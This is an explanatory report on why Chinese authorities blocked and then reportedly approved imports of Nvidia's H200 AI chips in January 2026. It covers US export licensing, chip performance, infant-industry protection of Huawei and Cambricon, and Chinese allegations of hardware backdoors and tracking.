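# Why Beijing blocked and then approved imports of Nvidia's H200 chips in January 2026

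## The H200, the two permissions it needed, and the events of January 2026

The H200 is a chip for artificial intelligence (AI) that the American company Nvidia sells to data centres. Until December 2025, the American government had refused to let Nvidia sell it to China at all. In mid-January 2026, Chinese customs authorities told customs agents that the chip could not enter China. On 28 January, journalists reported that the Chinese government had approved the purchase of more than 400,000 H200s by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, three of the country's largest internet companies. Chinese officials gave no public reason for either decision, so the explanations come from outsiders who inferred the government's motives from its actions.

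### What the chip does and where it ranks

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, and running it means multiplying and adding those numbers over and over. An AI chip can do thousands of these calculations at once, while an ordinary processor does only a few. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, identifies two qualities that decide how useful an AI chip is. Processing performance is the number of calculations the chip completes per second. Memory bandwidth is the amount of data that can move on and off the chip per second, which matters because the chip sits idle while it waits for data.

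Whether performance or bandwidth matters more depends on the job. Developers train a model by running enormous amounts of data through it and adjusting its numbers as they go. This keeps many chips busy together for a long time and requires both high performance and high bandwidth. Inference means running the finished model to answer its users. An answer takes far less calculation, and bandwidth is often the tighter limit, so companies can do much of this work on weaker chips. Both require many chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), another think tank, estimated that the biggest models need tens or hundreds of thousands of the latest chips, and noted that developers want still more for research. OpenAI used most of its computing power for research in 2024.

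The table ranks the relevant chips by processing performance, measured in the units used in US export rules. The scores come from Reuters' *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell* (2025).

| Chip | Maker | Processing performance | Multiple of the H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Nvidia | 2,368 | 1.0 |
| Ascend 910B | Huawei | 5,120 | 2.2 |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | 12,032 | 5.1 |
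| H200 | Nvidia | 15,840 | 6.7 |

Before December 2025, the H20 was the best chip Nvidia could legally sell in China. Nvidia had weakened it to meet the American limits. Huawei, the Chinese company whose Ascend chips are the main alternative to Nvidia's, already had two chips that beat it on this measure. No Chinese company had a chip that beat the H200. The H200 had 32 per cent more processing performance than the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip in January 2026, and 50 per cent more memory bandwidth (4.8 terabytes per second against 3.2).

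These scores probably overstate the 910C's performance. McGuire cites researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek who concluded that it performs 60 per cent as well as Nvidia's H100, which has the same processing core as the H200 but less memory. The scores in the table put it at 76 per cent. Software adds to Nvidia's lead, because most developers write their AI code for CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its chips, and moving to Huawei means rewriting that code and learning new tools. Reuters reported that Chinese internet companies continued to prefer Nvidia's H20 to faster domestic chips for this reason.

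The H200, released in 2024, was the best chip of Nvidia's Hopper generation, but by January 2026 Blackwell chips had replaced it at the top of the range. Early that month Nvidia announced that the next generation, Vera Rubin, was in full production. Estimates of how far the H200 had fallen behind varied. Nvidia, which had an interest in selling its new servers, advertised a tenfold gain over H200 servers on some models. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Institute for Progress, 2025) estimated that for the same money Blackwell gives about 1.5 times as much training. For inference, it estimated hardly any advantage on many jobs, but up to five times on the jobs that suit Blackwell best. The institute and McGuire were both arguing against the sale, so they had reason to stress what the older chip could still do. But it is hard to dispute the institute's finding that in December 2025,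 18 of the 20 most powerful computing clusters on public record ran mainly on Hopper chips.

### The American permission

An H200 needs permission from both the US and Chinese governments to reach a data centre in mainland China. The US Commerce Department must grant an export licence, which lets Nvidia ship the chip to a named buyer. The Chinese authorities must give the buyer an import approval, which lets it purchase the chip and bring it into the country.

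The United States took the first step towards granting its permission on 8 December 2025. President Donald Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China, and that he had informed China's leader, Xi Jinping, who "responded positively", as Boak (2025) reported in *Trump says he’ll allow Nvidia to sell advanced chips to ‘approved customers’*. Blackwell and Rubin chips stayed off limits, and the US government would take 25 per cent of the sales. A person familiar with the matter said in Reuters' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025) that administration officials regarded this as a middle course, because they did not want to send China the newest chips but feared that sending none would help Huawei. Sales were already in doubt, since the Chinese government had in practice kept out the H20 since about August.

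The Commerce Department turned the announcement into a rule on 13 January 2026. Until then its Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, had presumed that it would refuse any application to send such chips to China. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) it considers each application on its merits if the exporter can certify that it meets a list of conditions. The main ones are these:

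- An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must test samples from every shipment, on US soil, to confirm that the chips are as the exporter described them.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed 50 per cent of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States since the product came out.
- The exports may not delay American customers' orders or use factory capacity that would otherwise serve them.
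- The chips may not go to military or military-intelligence users, including users who rent them remotely. The buyer must screen its customers, and the exporter must give the bureau a list of intended remote users in China and several other countries.

The testing condition also gave the government a way to collect its 25 per cent without taxing exports, which the US Constitution forbids. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the H200, so a chip that must be tested in an American laboratory on its way from Taiwan to China enters the United States as an import. On 14 January Trump imposed a 25 per cent tariff on certain advanced chips. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* (2026) names the H200 as an example and exempts chips that companies import to build up the American technology industry. Chips in transit to China are not exempt,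 and Axios' *Trump imposes 25% tariff on some semiconductors, including Nvidia chips* (2026) treats the tariff as the government's way of collecting its share of Nvidia's China sales.

Even with full Chinese consent, the American 50 per cent cap, as it stood in January, would have delayed most of the H200 sales that Chinese companies wanted. They wanted about 2 million chips, and to ship that many Nvidia would first have had to ship 4 million to American customers. It had not made 4 million. McGuire puts Nvidia's output at about 4.5 million AI chips in 2025, a fifth of them Hoppers, and half that total in 2024. Even if every 2024 chip and every 2025 Hopper had been an H200, which is a large overestimate, the worldwide total would be only about 3.2 million. The cap was much less of an obstacle to a sale of 400,000, which required only 800,000 American sales.

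### The Chinese permission

No comparable document sets out the terms of the Chinese import approval. Chinese officials often steer companies by window guidance, meaning informal instructions given in private without a published rule. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters at a trade show in Las Vegas on 6 January that he did not expect "any press releases or any large declarations", according to The Standard's *Nvidia CEO says purchase orders not formal declaration will signal Chinese approval*. He said that if purchase orders arrived, it would mean his customers were able to place them.

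Each government decides without waiting for the other. At the end of January, after the reports that Chinese officials had approved purchases, Huang still described the H200 licence as "being finalised" and said he hoped that the Chinese government would "also" allow the sale. The headline of Business Recorder's report, *Nvidia’s CEO says China is still finalising license for H200* (2026), attributes the unfinished licence to China, but his wording fits the American licence better. By May the positions had reversed. The United States had cleared around ten Chinese buyers, but Nvidia had delivered nothing, as DIGITIMES noted in *US clears Nvidia’s H200 for China, but Beijing can still say no*.

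### From the orders to the block

Chinese companies sought H200s before either permission was granted. Reuters' *Nvidia sounds out TSMC on new H200 chip order* (2025), published on 31 December, cited five unnamed people as saying that Chinese companies, chiefly the big internet groups, had ordered more than 2 million H200s for 2026. Nvidia had 700,000 in stock, including about 100,000 GH200s, a variant that joins the chip to a central processor. It had asked TSMC to begin making more in the second quarter.

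Price explains some of the demand. Nvidia was quoting around $27,000 per chip, depending on volume, and a module of eight would cost about 1.5 million yuan. An eight-chip H20 module had sold for 1.2 million yuan, so buyers would pay a quarter more for roughly six times the performance. The price was also below the 1.75 million yuan or more that grey-market sellers were charging.

Chinese officials had not yet agreed to the imports. They worried that good foreign chips would slow the growth of the domestic industry. One proposal was a domestic purchase quota, which would let a company buy H200s only if it also bought a set share of Chinese chips. In the first week of January, officials reportedly asked some companies to pause their orders, according to *China reportedly tells tech firms to pause Nvidia H200 orders* (Nusca, 2026). Huang told reporters that same week that Nvidia had "fired up"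 its supply chain.

China blocked the H200 on or about 13 January, the day of the American rule. That Tuesday, officials summoned Chinese technology companies to meetings and told them not to buy the chip unless necessary. Reuters broke the story on Wednesday and also reported that customs authorities had told customs agents during the week that the H200 was not permitted to enter the country. One person described the officials' wording as "so severe that it is basically a ban for now", but added that this might change.

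The phrase "unless necessary" allowed some exceptions. The technology news site The Information reported that Tuesday that the government would approve purchases only in special circumstances, such as joint research and development with universities, and one of Reuters' sources confirmed that officials were discussing such exemptions.

The timing suggests that the block was not a reply to the American rule, although the two events fell on the same date. The rule was stamped as filed at 4.15 on Tuesday afternoon in Washington, when it was already Wednesday morning in Beijing. If the sources meant Tuesday in China, the meetings came first. Chinese officials could still have known roughly what was coming, because Trump had announced the policy five weeks earlier.

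On 16 January the Financial Times reported, citing two people with knowledge of the matter, that makers of H200 parts had paused production after China blocked shipments of the chip. *Nvidia suppliers halt H200 output after China blocks chip shipments* (2026), a summary of that story by the Azerbaijani news agency Report, specifically mentions makers of printed circuit boards. They had been working around the clock for deliveries that Nvidia planned to begin as early as March. Reuters could not immediately verify the halt (Dey, 2026, *Nvidia H200 chip parts suppliers halt output after China blocks shipments*).

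### The approval and the sums involved

Huang arrived in Shanghai on Friday 23 January for Nvidia's annual celebrations with its Chinese staff, then went on to Beijing and other cities. On Wednesday 28 January Reuters reported that the government had approved H200 purchases by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent during his visit. The Standard, which carried the fullest version of the report, put the combined total at more than 400,000 chips and said other companies were queuing for later approvals. The approvals came with conditions that officials were still finalising.

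At $27,000 a chip, the quantities in these reports come to the following:

| | Chips | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese orders for 2026, as Reuters reported them | 2,000,000 | $54 billion |
| Chinese orders that Nvidia expected, as the Financial Times reported them | 1,000,000 | $27 billion |
| Nvidia's stock at the end of December | 700,000 | $18.9 billion |
| Purchases approved by 28 January | 400,000 | $10.8 billion |

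The approval covered a fifth of the larger order figure, or two-fifths of the smaller. Nvidia could have filled the approved orders from stock with 300,000 chips left over, so a shortage does not explain why none shipped. The American government's 25 per cent would have been $2.7 billion if it applied to the full price.

All these values are rough. Reuters' sources called the price a ballpark figure, and the order and approval totals are minimums ("more than"). Huang said at the end of January that Nvidia had received no purchase orders from China, which can hardly be true if companies had signed for $54 billion worth of chips in December. The 2 million "orders" are better understood as requests that customers had made in case both governments agreed. The demand was probably real. ByteDance alone planned to spend about 100 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2026 if Beijing let it buy H200s,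 according to the South China Morning Post. At the price of an eight-chip module, that would buy about 530,000 H200s, more than Beijing approved for three companies together.

Colossus, the largest AI data centre in operation in late 2025, belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI and held the equivalent of about 275,000 H200s by McGuire's count. An even split of the 400,000 chips would have given each of the three Chinese companies about 133,000, or about half the capacity of Colossus. The Carnegie Endowment had argued in December that the important question was whether China got a few hundred thousand chips of this class or several million, and the January approval was at the low end of that range.

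### How firm the evidence is

Both Chinese decisions are known only through anonymous sources. Reuters based its account of the block on three people briefed on the customs instruction and three who described the meetings. The customs administration did not respond to its questions, and neither did the two bodies with the most say over industrial policy, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and China's main economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC). The sources did not know whether the measure was a formal ban or a temporary one, and Reuters could not establish whether it applied to existing orders. Similar reports from other outlets make the existence of some kind of block about as certain as anonymous reporting can make it. *China tightens tech supply chains with Nvidia H200 curbs, software ban* (2026), from the regulatory news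 service MLex, reports that server makers and technology companies received a customs notice to halt imports, and the Financial Times cited two sources of its own on the consequences.

The evidence for the approval is weaker. Reuters expanded its story over a day. The version in Business Recorder's *China gives green light to importing first batch of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) cites two sources and reports "several hundred thousand" chips. The version in TRT World's *China approves first Nvidia H200 chip imports as Beijing recalibrates AI policy* (2026) cites three sources and reports 400,000, and the fullest version cites four sources. The Wall Street Journal and others also reported an approval, according to LexisNexis' *Nvidia boss hopeful of China allowing chip sales*. But a fifth person told Reuters that the licences were too restrictive and that customers were not turning them into purchase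 orders.

On 29 January, after landing in Taipei, Huang called the Reuters report "fake news". He said the Chinese government was "still deciding" and Nvidia had no orders, according to Focus Taiwan's *Nvidia H200 China sales await Beijing nod* (2026). When asked about the approval the same day, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman neither confirmed nor denied it and referred the reporter to "the relevant Chinese authorities", according to Wallstreetcn's *China has approved the import of the first batch of NVIDIA H200* (2026). Global Trade Alert, a database of trade measures, included the word "reportedly" in the title of its entry, *Government reportedly allows several Chinese firms to import of Nvidia H200* (2026).

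Huang's denial and the Reuters report may both be accurate. Officials may have told three companies that they could buy H200s on terms still under discussion, and the companies may have waited to learn the terms before ordering. Nvidia would then have received no orders, and Huang had said he would count only orders as evidence of approval. He also had a reason to be cautious, because a seller waiting on Chinese officials gains little by announcing their decision for them. Most likely, officials had given permission in principle, but no sales had yet followed. A US official told Congress on 24 February that Nvidia had still sold no H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

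If that account is right, the two decisions differed less than "blocked" and "approved" suggest. In mid-January companies could buy the chips only if they had a special need, and at the end of the month three of them could buy a limited number on conditions they disliked.

### The explanations on offer

When it broke the news of the block, Reuters could not say whether the government wanted an outright ban to help domestic chip companies, was still working out its restrictions, or was preparing a bargaining position for talks with Washington. Analysts have since put forward four main explanations:

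- Officials wanted to keep customers for Huawei and the other Chinese chipmakers.
- They distrusted American chips as a security risk, and American supply as something that Washington could cut off again.
- They held back approval to gain leverage in negotiations with the United States.
- Chinese companies needed more computing power than domestic chips could provide, and officials rationed H200 imports to meet the need without giving up the aim of self-sufficiency.

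## Protecting Chinese chipmakers

David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, gave the first explanation for the block a month before it happened. On 12 December 2025, four days after Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, Sacks told an interviewer that the Chinese were "rejecting our chips", as Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025) reported the next day. Sacks thought the reason was that "they want semiconductor independence", and he added that they wanted to "prop up and subsidize Huawei", according to TTNews' *China Turns Away Nvidia H200 Despite US Export Approval*, a fuller version of the same story.

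Sacks showed no sign of inside knowledge about the Chinese decision. He was relying on a news article he had seen that day, and the Chinese government had not yet publicly accepted or refused the chip. But he knew the American side because he had backed the sale. He said part of the plan was to take market share from Huawei by selling China chips that were good but not the best, and that the Chinese government had "figured that out". Chinese officials who followed American news could learn from this interview that the White House meant the H200 to hurt Huawei.

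Some Chinese commentators read the offer in the same way. Hu Xijin, a former editor of the state-run newspaper Global Times, called it a *yangmou*, or "strategy in plain sight", in an article that Geopolitechs' *To Buy or Not to Buy?* summarises. A *yangmou* works even when the target sees through it, because the bait is worth having. Here the bait was a better chip than any Chinese company could make. Hu thought that Chinese companies would come to depend on it and that China would feel less urgency about developing its own. He still accepted limited purchases if every order sped up China's technological progress.

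Global Times made a similar argument in the week of the block. Its editorial, 环球时报's *美国“放行”H200,映照中国科技自立自强*, accuses Washington of supplying limited amounts of second-best technology to slow China's work on advanced chipmaking. An English version, SHIO's *US' conditional sales of H200 AI chips mirror China’s technological self-reliance* (2026), is dated 15 January.

Economic Daily, another state newspaper, had run a commentary in December on how Chinese technology was moving beyond emergency substitution. The newspaper noted that Chinese AI chips had already entered official procurement lists. In *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, a review of Chinese writing about the H200, Wang and Delach infer that the newspaper was hinting that Nvidia's presence would hold Chinese chipmakers back.

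None of these writers spoke for the officials who made the decision, but reports from December described official thinking more directly. According to Geopolitechs, the reports said officials would consider H200 purchases only if these did not undermine the long-term goal of technological self-sufficiency.

### How keeping a chip out could help

Economists call the reasoning behind such a policy the infant-industry argument. Alexander Hamilton made a version of it for American manufacturers in 1791. A new industry starts with high costs and poor products, and improves mainly by making and selling things. If an established foreign competitor takes the customers, the new industry never gets that practice. So the government keeps foreign competitors out for a while, accepts that domestic buyers will pay more for worse goods, and opens the market once its own companies can compete.

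For AI chipmakers, the first benefit of protection is money for production. Cambricon, a Beijing company and Huawei's best-known domestic rival, designs chips and pays others to make them. It has to buy manufacturing capacity and memory months before it has anything to sell, so it needs to be fairly sure of its customers. At the end of September 2026 it held 11.67 billion yuan of inventory and had paid suppliers another 3.04 billion in advance, according to 郑 (2026), in *寒武纪前三季度营收净利润双双翻倍*, a report for the Chinese financial outlet Yicai. Together, these sums were 1.5 times the company's revenue for the previous nine months.

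Cambricon's bet depended on a few large buyers staying with it. ByteDance accounted for more than half of its orders, according to a Chinese commentary translated in ChinaTalk's *H200s Sale*. ByteDance also wanted H200s, so letting it buy them freely could have seriously hurt Cambricon.

Chinese chipmakers also learn how to improve their chips when customers use them. Chips that pass their maker's tests can still fail when thousands of them run together for weeks, and engineers find many of the faults only by running them that way. Huawei's engineers can learn what to fix in the next generation of Ascend chips from data centres that use the current one, but not from data centres that use H200s.

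A company switching to Huawei's Ascend chips does most of the software work for its first order, and the second needs much less. If the company publishes its code, other buyers can skip some of the work too, and Huawei has to send fewer engineers to help each new customer.

### How CUDA works against Chinese chips

The same process has favoured Nvidia for almost twenty years. AI developers usually write in a general language such as Python and use ready-made routines for the heavy steps, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers, instead of writing detailed instructions for the chip. Specialists have tuned each routine to the way a particular chip stores and moves data. CUDA has a huge stock of these routines. Huawei's equivalent platform, CANN, has fewer, so a developer who moves to Ascend may find a routine missing or slow and have to write or fix it.

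Even switching from one Nvidia generation to the next takes work. An industry analyst told the Chinese outlet Tencent Technology, in another piece translated by ChinaTalk, that Chinese customers had built all their models for Hopper chips and would have had to redo their routines, tools and underlying software for Blackwell. If he was right, the H200 was a greater threat to Ascend than its age suggests. It was the most powerful Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could use almost immediately, and every month of use would have added to the code that ties them to Nvidia.

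Concern in China about dependence on Nvidia's software predates the H200 offer. Wang and Delach note that People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, ran an interview in July 2025 that warned of Nvidia using CUDA to lock in customers. One of the commentaries in ChinaTalk's selection estimated that Chinese software platforms needed another two or three years to catch up.

Some people in the industry think the danger is exaggerated. A representative of a Chinese cloud company told the business magazine Caixin that China had once imported all its computers and eventually made its own. That example is not very reassuring, because the Chinese government is still campaigning to replace Intel processors and Oracle databases in state offices, decades after Chinese factories learned to build computers.

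A better reason for optimism appeared on 30 September 2026, when DeepSeek published a set of software components for Huawei's Ascend chips. One of them lets developers use the same Python commands on Nvidia and Huawei chips, according to *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (roughly "Huawei hasn't enough AI chips to sell"), a 2026 article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅). The components make it easier to move a model from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's, but they don't move a whole model automatically, and engineers still have to tune and test the result. A protectionist could call them a success for protection, since Chinese developers had more reason to write such code while Nvidia's chips were hard to get. But an imported H200 can do less harm to Chinese chipmakers as it becomes easier to run the same code on both makers' chips.

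### State support before and after the block

The government was already helping Chinese chipmakers when Trump made his offer. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Adds Huawei, Cambricon AI Chips to Procurement List* relays a Financial Times report that MIIT had added AI processors from Huawei and Cambricon to an official procurement list, the first Chinese AI chips to be included. The story appeared on 10 December 2025, but officials had reportedly acted before Trump's announcement on 8 December. Trivium China (2025) identifies the list as the catalogue for *xinchuang*, the campaign to replace Western hardware and software in sensitive state systems.

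In May 2026 two state security bodies certified nine Chinese AI chips from seven companies, including Huawei and Alibaba. Tom's Hardware's *China adds homegrown AI chips to 'secure and reliable' procurement list* notes that Cambricon was missing from the list, though companies decide whether to submit chips for certification.

The reported subsidies are less certain. On 12 December 2025, the day of the Sacks interview, Bloomberg reported that officials were considering 200 billion to 500 billion yuan ($28 billion to $70 billion) in subsidies and other financing for the chip industry. The commonly quoted $70 billion is the top of this range. According to Financial Express' *China prepares $70 bn in chip sector incentives* (2025), which reprints part of the Bloomberg story, officials had not yet settled the amounts or the recipients. Wang and Delach write as if the government were already paying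 out the money, which goes beyond what Bloomberg's sources said.

Orders seem to matter much more than grants, at least for Cambricon. 寒武纪's *2026年第三季度报告* (2026), the company's quarterly report, lists 123 million yuan of government subsidies among its one-off gains for the first nine months of 2026, when its net profit was 3.71 billion yuan. The subsidy figure excludes regular support tied to the company's ordinary business, so the full amount may be higher.

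Procurement lists steer government agencies and state-owned enterprises, a market that Nvidia could not enter anyway. They do not apply to the private companies that wanted H200s, such as ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, which can choose their own chips unless officials tell them otherwise. Wu Zihao, a former TSMC engineer who runs the Chinese company Ronghe Semiconductor, said in an interview translated by ChinaTalk that Nvidia and Chinese chipmakers really competed only for the big cloud companies. Judging by the small number of chips that Chinese makers had shipped, he thought that none of these companies relied mainly on Chinese chips.

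An import block was one way to change that, and it had a precedent. Officials had reportedly barred ByteDance from using more Nvidia chips in new data centres, according to Counterpoint Research's *Can NVIDIA GPUs Fit into China’s AI Chip Self-sufficiency Plan?* (2025).

### What Chinese chipmakers ship

China's AI chip industry was already large by 2025. The research company IDC counted about 4 million AI accelerator cards shipped in China that year, including 1.65 million from Chinese makers. The table uses the IDC figures in The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. The last two rows are calculated from the totals.

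| Maker | Cards shipped in China, 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,200,000 | 55% |
| Huawei | 812,000 | 20% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 265,000 | 7% |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | 3% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 116,000 | 3% |
| Other Chinese makers | about 340,000 | 9% |
| AMD (United States) | about 160,000 | 4% |

Forecasts for 2026 show Chinese chipmakers gaining market share, but estimates of the 2025 shares differ. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reported in June that TrendForce, a research company in Taipei, expected Chinese chips to take 79 per cent of the country's AI server market, up from 66 per cent in 2025. The research firm Bernstein expected Nvidia's share to fall from about 40 per cent to 8 per cent and Huawei's to rise to about 50 per cent, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). IDC put Nvidia's 2025 share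 at 55 per cent, well above Bernstein's starting figure, so the direction of change in these estimates is more trustworthy than the exact shares.

DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* forecasts that Chinese companies will ship 2.12 million high-end cloud accelerators in 2026, 136 per cent more than in 2025. This implies that they shipped about 900,000 in 2025, slightly more than half of IDC's count of all Chinese cards, presumably because DIGITIMES leaves out the weaker ones.

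The companies' own figures are more recent. Cambricon had its best quarter since listing in 2020 in July to September 2026, when revenue rose 104 per cent on a year earlier to 3.53 billion yuan, according to Yicai Global's *Cambricon Announces Record Third-Quarter Results Amid AI Boom* (2026). It aimed to ship 500,000 chips over the year, more than four times IDC's figure for 2025. Huawei projected $12 billion in revenue from AI processors. Xu Zhijun, one of its rotating chairmen, told journalists that, according to Huawei's data, Ascend had probably overtaken Nvidia in China. As 虎嗅 points out, he gave no market shares and did not explain how Huawei had counted.

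### The objection that Chinese chips were selling out anyway

In January 2026 Chinese chipmakers already had more customers than chips, which is evidence against the view that the government was protecting their sales. Wu estimated that Chinese cloud companies needed at least 4 million AI chips, and that Cambricon had shipped 70,000 to 80,000 in 2025 and would ship about 150,000 in 2026. IDC later counted 116,000 for 2025, which is more than Wu estimated but still less than 3 per cent of 4 million.

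The chipmakers also could not easily produce more. Most of them compete for production slots at SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer that makes their advanced chips, and its factories ran at over 93 per cent of capacity in 2025. Only about a fifth of the chips from its most advanced lines reportedly worked, against 60 per cent at TSMC. One analyst at a chip design company cited a Bernstein forecast that Chinese capacity would not grow much until around 2027, and concluded that there was no strong economic reason to block the H200. If every working Ascend chip already has a buyer, Huawei loses no sales to imported H200s, which go to companies that would otherwise have had no chip.

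If Chinese makers ship 2.12 million working chips in 2026 and cloud companies need 4 million, the shortage is about 1.9 million, close to the 2 million H200s that Chinese companies had asked Nvidia for. This rough estimate assumes that all chips are equal and that every Chinese one goes to a cloud company, so the true shortage is probably larger.

The chip industry was not united in favour of protection either. In early January Wei Shaojun, vice-chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, told Global Times that a "reasonable flow" of high-end computing power would help AI development, 倪 and 文 report in *美政府“放行”后,外媒议论英伟达H200在华销售前景*.

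Events in 2026 supported most of this objection. Output grew faster than the Bernstein forecast suggests, but demand still exceeded supply. *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reported that the 910C had sold out by August. In September, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) noted that Huawei was bringing forward its next chips while admitting that it could not meet demand. Xu told journalists much the same and urged his suppliers to produce more, and faster.

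Still, imports can hurt a chipmaker that sells its whole output, because it may have to lower its prices. In September 2026 Huawei's dealers were quoting more than 250,000 yuan for a card with the Ascend 950DT, its new training chip, and prices had risen by 20 to 50 per cent in two months. In December 2025 Nvidia had offered a module of eight H200s at about 187,500 yuan per chip. Analysts consider the Ascend 950 series roughly comparable to the H200. The price comparison is loose, since quotes are not final prices and the cost of memory has pushed up everyone's prices. But probably few buyers would have paid Huawei's price if they could have bought as many H200s as they wanted at Nvidia's. Cambricon's net profit was about 40 per cent of its third-quarter revenue, which also suggests that competition was not doing much to keep its prices down.

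The more important reply is that protection is about the customers Chinese chipmakers will need later. Wu himself, whose numbers the objection relies on, thought that H200 imports might do no harm in the short term, but that China's dependence on Nvidia's software could become impossible to reverse. Cambricon will need many more customers if it is to meet its target of at least 100 billion yuan in total revenue from 2026 to 2028. At its present rate it will take in about 14 billion in 2026, so it would have to average three times as much a year in 2027 and 2028. By then it will have many more chips to sell, and it will need buyers whose code does not depend on CUDA.

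Investors seem to have worried about this too. Shares in Cambricon and Hygon, another Chinese chipmaker, fell on the news that the United States would allow H200 sales, although the market was short of chips. In August 2026 Nvidia warned its shareholders that its exclusion from Chinese data centres was helping competitors build up customers and developers.

This reply supports only part of the infant-industry argument. It works for software and for experience in use, where the benefit depends on who buys the chips. It works less well for production, because extra orders cannot give China the extreme ultraviolet machines used in the most advanced chip factories, which Chinese engineers are still trying to develop. Despite strong demand for AI chips, SMIC planned to invest about as much in 2026 as the $8.1 billion it had invested the year before.

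Counterpoint Research argues that H200 imports could speed up Chinese progress by giving domestic designers a real product to beat. This is the usual argument against protecting infant industries, which can become complacent and fail to mature. The argument is weaker here than in most industries because Chinese cloud companies already had Hopper chips, so designers hardly needed new imports to learn what they were competing with.

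### What protection predicts about approvals

If this explanation is right, officials had no need to refuse every H200. A small number would create little new dependence on CUDA, and a complete ban would hurt the AI companies that are supposed to become Huawei's customers. Officials would therefore have wanted to approve only a few chips, and only for work that Chinese chips could not do. In practice that meant training large models, because domestic chips already handled much of the inference. Counterpoint recommended almost the same division, with Nvidia's chips for training and Chinese ones for inference.

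Officials protecting Chinese chipmakers would therefore be stricter about the H20 than about the H200, although the H20 is far weaker. A cloud company's representative told Caixin that Chinese chips performed only about as well as the H20 in practice. The H20 therefore competed directly for the inference work that Huawei and Cambricon were best placed to win, while the H200 could do training that their chips could not. The Chinese government had kept out the H20 since August 2025, and in January it made exceptions for the H200.

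The exemption for university research that officials discussed in mid-January is consistent with the prediction. The approval two weeks later is harder to reconcile with it, because the 400,000 chips equaled half of Huawei's 2025 shipments and more than three times Cambricon's, and one of the three buyers was Cambricon's largest customer. Beijing could still have approved the imports with its chipmakers as its main concern if it limited the chips to training and meant the approval as a stopgap. It should then have let in fewer H200s as Chinese output grew, regardless of its relations with Washington.

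## Distrust of American chips and of American supply

Xiang Ligang, a prominent Chinese technology commentator, predicted in December 2025 that China would import very few H200s, if any. His main reason, Geopolitechs reported, was distrust. He thought Nvidia's chips lacked "usage security", because Americans might be able to monitor or control them after the sale, and "supply security", because Washington could approve sales one day and ban them the next.

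People often mention these worries together, but they call for different precautions. A government that feared a hidden switch would keep the chip away from anything important, even if it fully trusted the deliveries. If it feared only a cut-off, it could use the chip anywhere, as long as its companies could cope when deliveries stopped.

### The backdoor allegations against the H20

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia and told it to explain the "backdoor" risks of its H20 chip and hand over supporting documents. A backdoor is a hidden way into a device that bypasses its owner. The regulator relied on China's Cybersecurity Law, Data Security Law and Personal Information Protection Law, according to TRT World (2025).

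The CAC gave two grounds, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*. It said that American lawmakers had called for exported chips to carry tracking features, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. It did not name the experts.

The American proposals were real. Trivium China's *CAC targets Nvidia’s H20 chip over “backdoor” concerns* (2025) notes that in May 2025 Representative Bill Foster proposed a bill that would make Nvidia build tracking into its chips to prevent smuggling to China. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published a week before the summons, also discussed location checks. Another bill, the Chip Security Act, would have required location tracking for the most advanced AI chips. According to CPO Magazine, it would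 also have allowed other unspecified mechanisms for "any national security or foreign policy objective" that the commerce secretary approved.

Representative Bill Huizenga, a sponsor of the legislation, told the Washington Post that it would not require "spyware" or "kill switches", and called claims that it would "disingenuous", according to Dataconomy's *Nvidia denies H20 AI chip back doors for China* (2025). He may well have been right about the bill, but a Chinese official could reasonably wonder whether a future commerce secretary might add further requirements.

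The bills were still proposals, and Nvidia had launched the H20 two years before anyone wrote them, so they were not evidence of what the H20 contained. They were also aimed at smuggling. Tracking could reveal that a chip sold to a company in Malaysia had ended up in China, but if Nvidia sold an H20 openly to Alibaba, its presence in China would already be known. Tracking would matter more for the H200, because the American rule bars military users and a location check might show that a licensed buyer had passed its chips on to someone else.

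Nvidia denied the allegation on the day of the summons. Yicai Global's *Nvidia Says Its Chips Have No Backdoor Security Risks Amid Chinese Concerns* reported the company's statement that cybersecurity was critically important to it and that its chips had no backdoors through which anyone could remotely access or control them. Nvidia wanted to sell the chips, so it would have said this whether or not it was true. But it also had a strong reason not to build a backdoor, because customers in every country would have cause to leave if somebody found one.

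### What is known about tracking and remote shutdown

Nvidia later introduced software that can check roughly where a chip is. According to Tom's Hardware's *US eases Nvidia export restrictions*, it combines secure data reports from the chip with measurements of network delay. The delay limits how far away the chip can be, because a signal travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server sends a message to a chip and gets the reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. Checks from several servers narrow the area. The method can distinguish a chip in Shanghai from one in Singapore, but it could not easily show which Shanghai data centre a chip is in.

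Customers can choose whether to use the software. Nvidia describes it as a tool for managing data centres and says it cannot switch off or control chips remotely. But the CAC has questioned whether the software is a backdoor.

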